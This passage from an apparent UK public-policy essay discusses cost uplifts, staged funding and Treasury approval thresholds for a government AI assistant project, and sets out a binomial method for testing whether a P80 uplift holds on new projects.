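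Unlike a percentage, though, the list tells the team what to do next. De Reyck and colleagues advise using uplifts at the early stages and moving to quantified risk assessment once the team knows the project well. They found that Network Rail's assessments had become fairly accurate but still needed small uplifts, of 18% falling to 4%, probably because estimators set their best and worst cases too close together. The Department for Transport advises calculating both figures and explaining any large difference. This approach is also best for the assistant, with the uplift as the default until AI teams can show that their own assessments are accurate.

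The third alternative is to commit less money at a time. HM Treasury's *Agile digital and IT projects* lets a department spend up to £750,000 from its own budget on "discovery" and "alpha", the stages in which a team researches the problem and then builds a trial version. The Cabinet Office's digital spending controls still apply. The team must demonstrate a working alpha before it gets money for "beta", when it builds the service and tests it with real users. Reviews might then follow every 6 to 12 months.

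Suppose the department spends £500,000 on an alpha for the assistant. Without it, the team would spend £3 million before finding out whether the model could handle the files. The alpha pays for itself if the chance of failure is greater than one in six. If the chance is one in four, the alpha saves an average of £250,000 net.

The alpha needs no uplift because its budget is fixed and the department can stop when the money runs out. If the work proves harder than expected, the team will learn less for its £500,000, but it won't overspend. A later stage also needs no uplift if it has a firm spending limit, it ends with something useful, and the department could realistically refuse to fund the next stage.

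Most of the assistant's build fails the second condition. A half-finished connection to the case system is worth almost nothing, so a department that has spent £2 million on it will find it very hard to refuse another £2 million. The department also has to compare the whole cost with the whole benefit in the economic case, however it releases the money. Staging can replace an uplift for a pilot and reduces the amount at risk afterwards, but the estimate for the full system still needs an uplift.

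A successful pilot changes this less than sponsors may hope. Government Digital Service's *What we learned from the Prime Minister’s AI Exemplars programme* (2026) reports that departments piloted AI well but expanding beyond pilots was "slow and resource intensive". Teams ran into procurement constraints and data that was not ready, problems that a small trial on a few hundred tidy files can easily avoid.

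The Treasury's thresholds also create a practical problem. Digital projects costing more than £10 million, counting costs through the first two years of live running, need their own business case, while smaller low-risk ones can win approval as part of a wider programme. The assistant's base estimate on that measure is £6 million. Adding a 50% uplift to the build cost raises it to £8 million, and adding the Treasury's 200% raises it to £14 million. HM Treasury doesn't specify whether the uplift counts towards the threshold, so a sponsor who wanted less scrutiny would leave it out.

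The UK government is testing a more ambitious form of staging. Its review of digital spending found that the benefits of projects such as those using generative AI could be too speculative for an ordinary business case. Under the new model, a team gets its next payment if it demonstrates progress; otherwise the money goes elsewhere. Pilots began in September 2025, and the Government Digital Service planned to assemble the evidence in December 2026 and refine the models in March 2027. The results would be more useful if they included each stage's forecast cost.

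### Testing an uplift on new projects

An uplift that fits the records it came from may still not fit new projects. To test this, the owner of the uplift table has to publish the percentage before the new projects' costs are known. The owner should also fix the category, the business case stage, the method for measuring cost and the date of the count, so that nobody can choose a favourable definition later. The owner then applies the uplift to every new project in the category and counts how many overrun by more than that percentage.

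If the figure is a true P80, about one project in five should exceed it. Among 20 projects, the expected number is four, but chance alone will often produce three or six. The probabilities come from the binomial distribution, which assumes that the projects are independent:

| Projects over the P80, out of 20 | Probability if the P80 is right | Sensible response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | 7% | Check whether the uplift is too high or teams are padding their estimates |
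| 2 to 6 | 84% | Keep the uplift |
| 7 | 5% | Keep it, but look at the causes |
| 8 or more | 3% | Recalculate it with the new records |

Eight of the 20 projects, or 40%, have exceeded a limit that only 20% should exceed, so the supposed P80 has performed like a P60. With so few projects, though, the true chance of overspending could be anywhere from about 19% to 64%.

The 3% also assumes that the original P80 was exact. If analysts took it from only 20 old records, by ranking the overruns from smallest to largest and using the 16th, it could easily have been too low. Allowing for that, eight or more of the next 20 projects would exceed it about 15% of the time, even if AI projects had not changed. A department needs a higher figure whether the old one was too low from the start or has become out of date.

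A test on 20 projects will miss many bad uplifts. If the true share of projects over the limit were 40%, there would still be a 42% chance that seven or fewer of the 20 exceeded it. With 50 projects and a threshold of 16, the chance of missing such an uplift falls to about 10%. The owner should therefore publish the count each year and keep adding to it, rather than announce that an uplift "works" after the first 20 projects.

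Unfinished projects also need a rule, because easy projects finish first and counting only completed ones would make the early results too favourable, like those from the rail sample without its large schemes. Any project that has already spent more than its P80 should count as an overrun, even if it is unfinished, and so should any project that stopped because its costs were out of control. The final assessment should wait until every project approved in the chosen period has finished or stopped.

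Counting overruns won't show whether teams spent the allowance because it was there, since an uplift could pass that test even if every project spent exactly the amount available. If many projects finish just under their P80, the owner should compare teams that held the money themselves with teams whose department held it centrally. The owner should also compare total spending with the total forecast using the mean uplift, because two or three very large overruns could exhaust a central reserve even if only four projects in 20 exceed their P80.

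If departments approved 20 similar AI systems during 2027, and each took between 18 and 27 months to build, the first complete result would arrive around the end of 2029 or early 2030.
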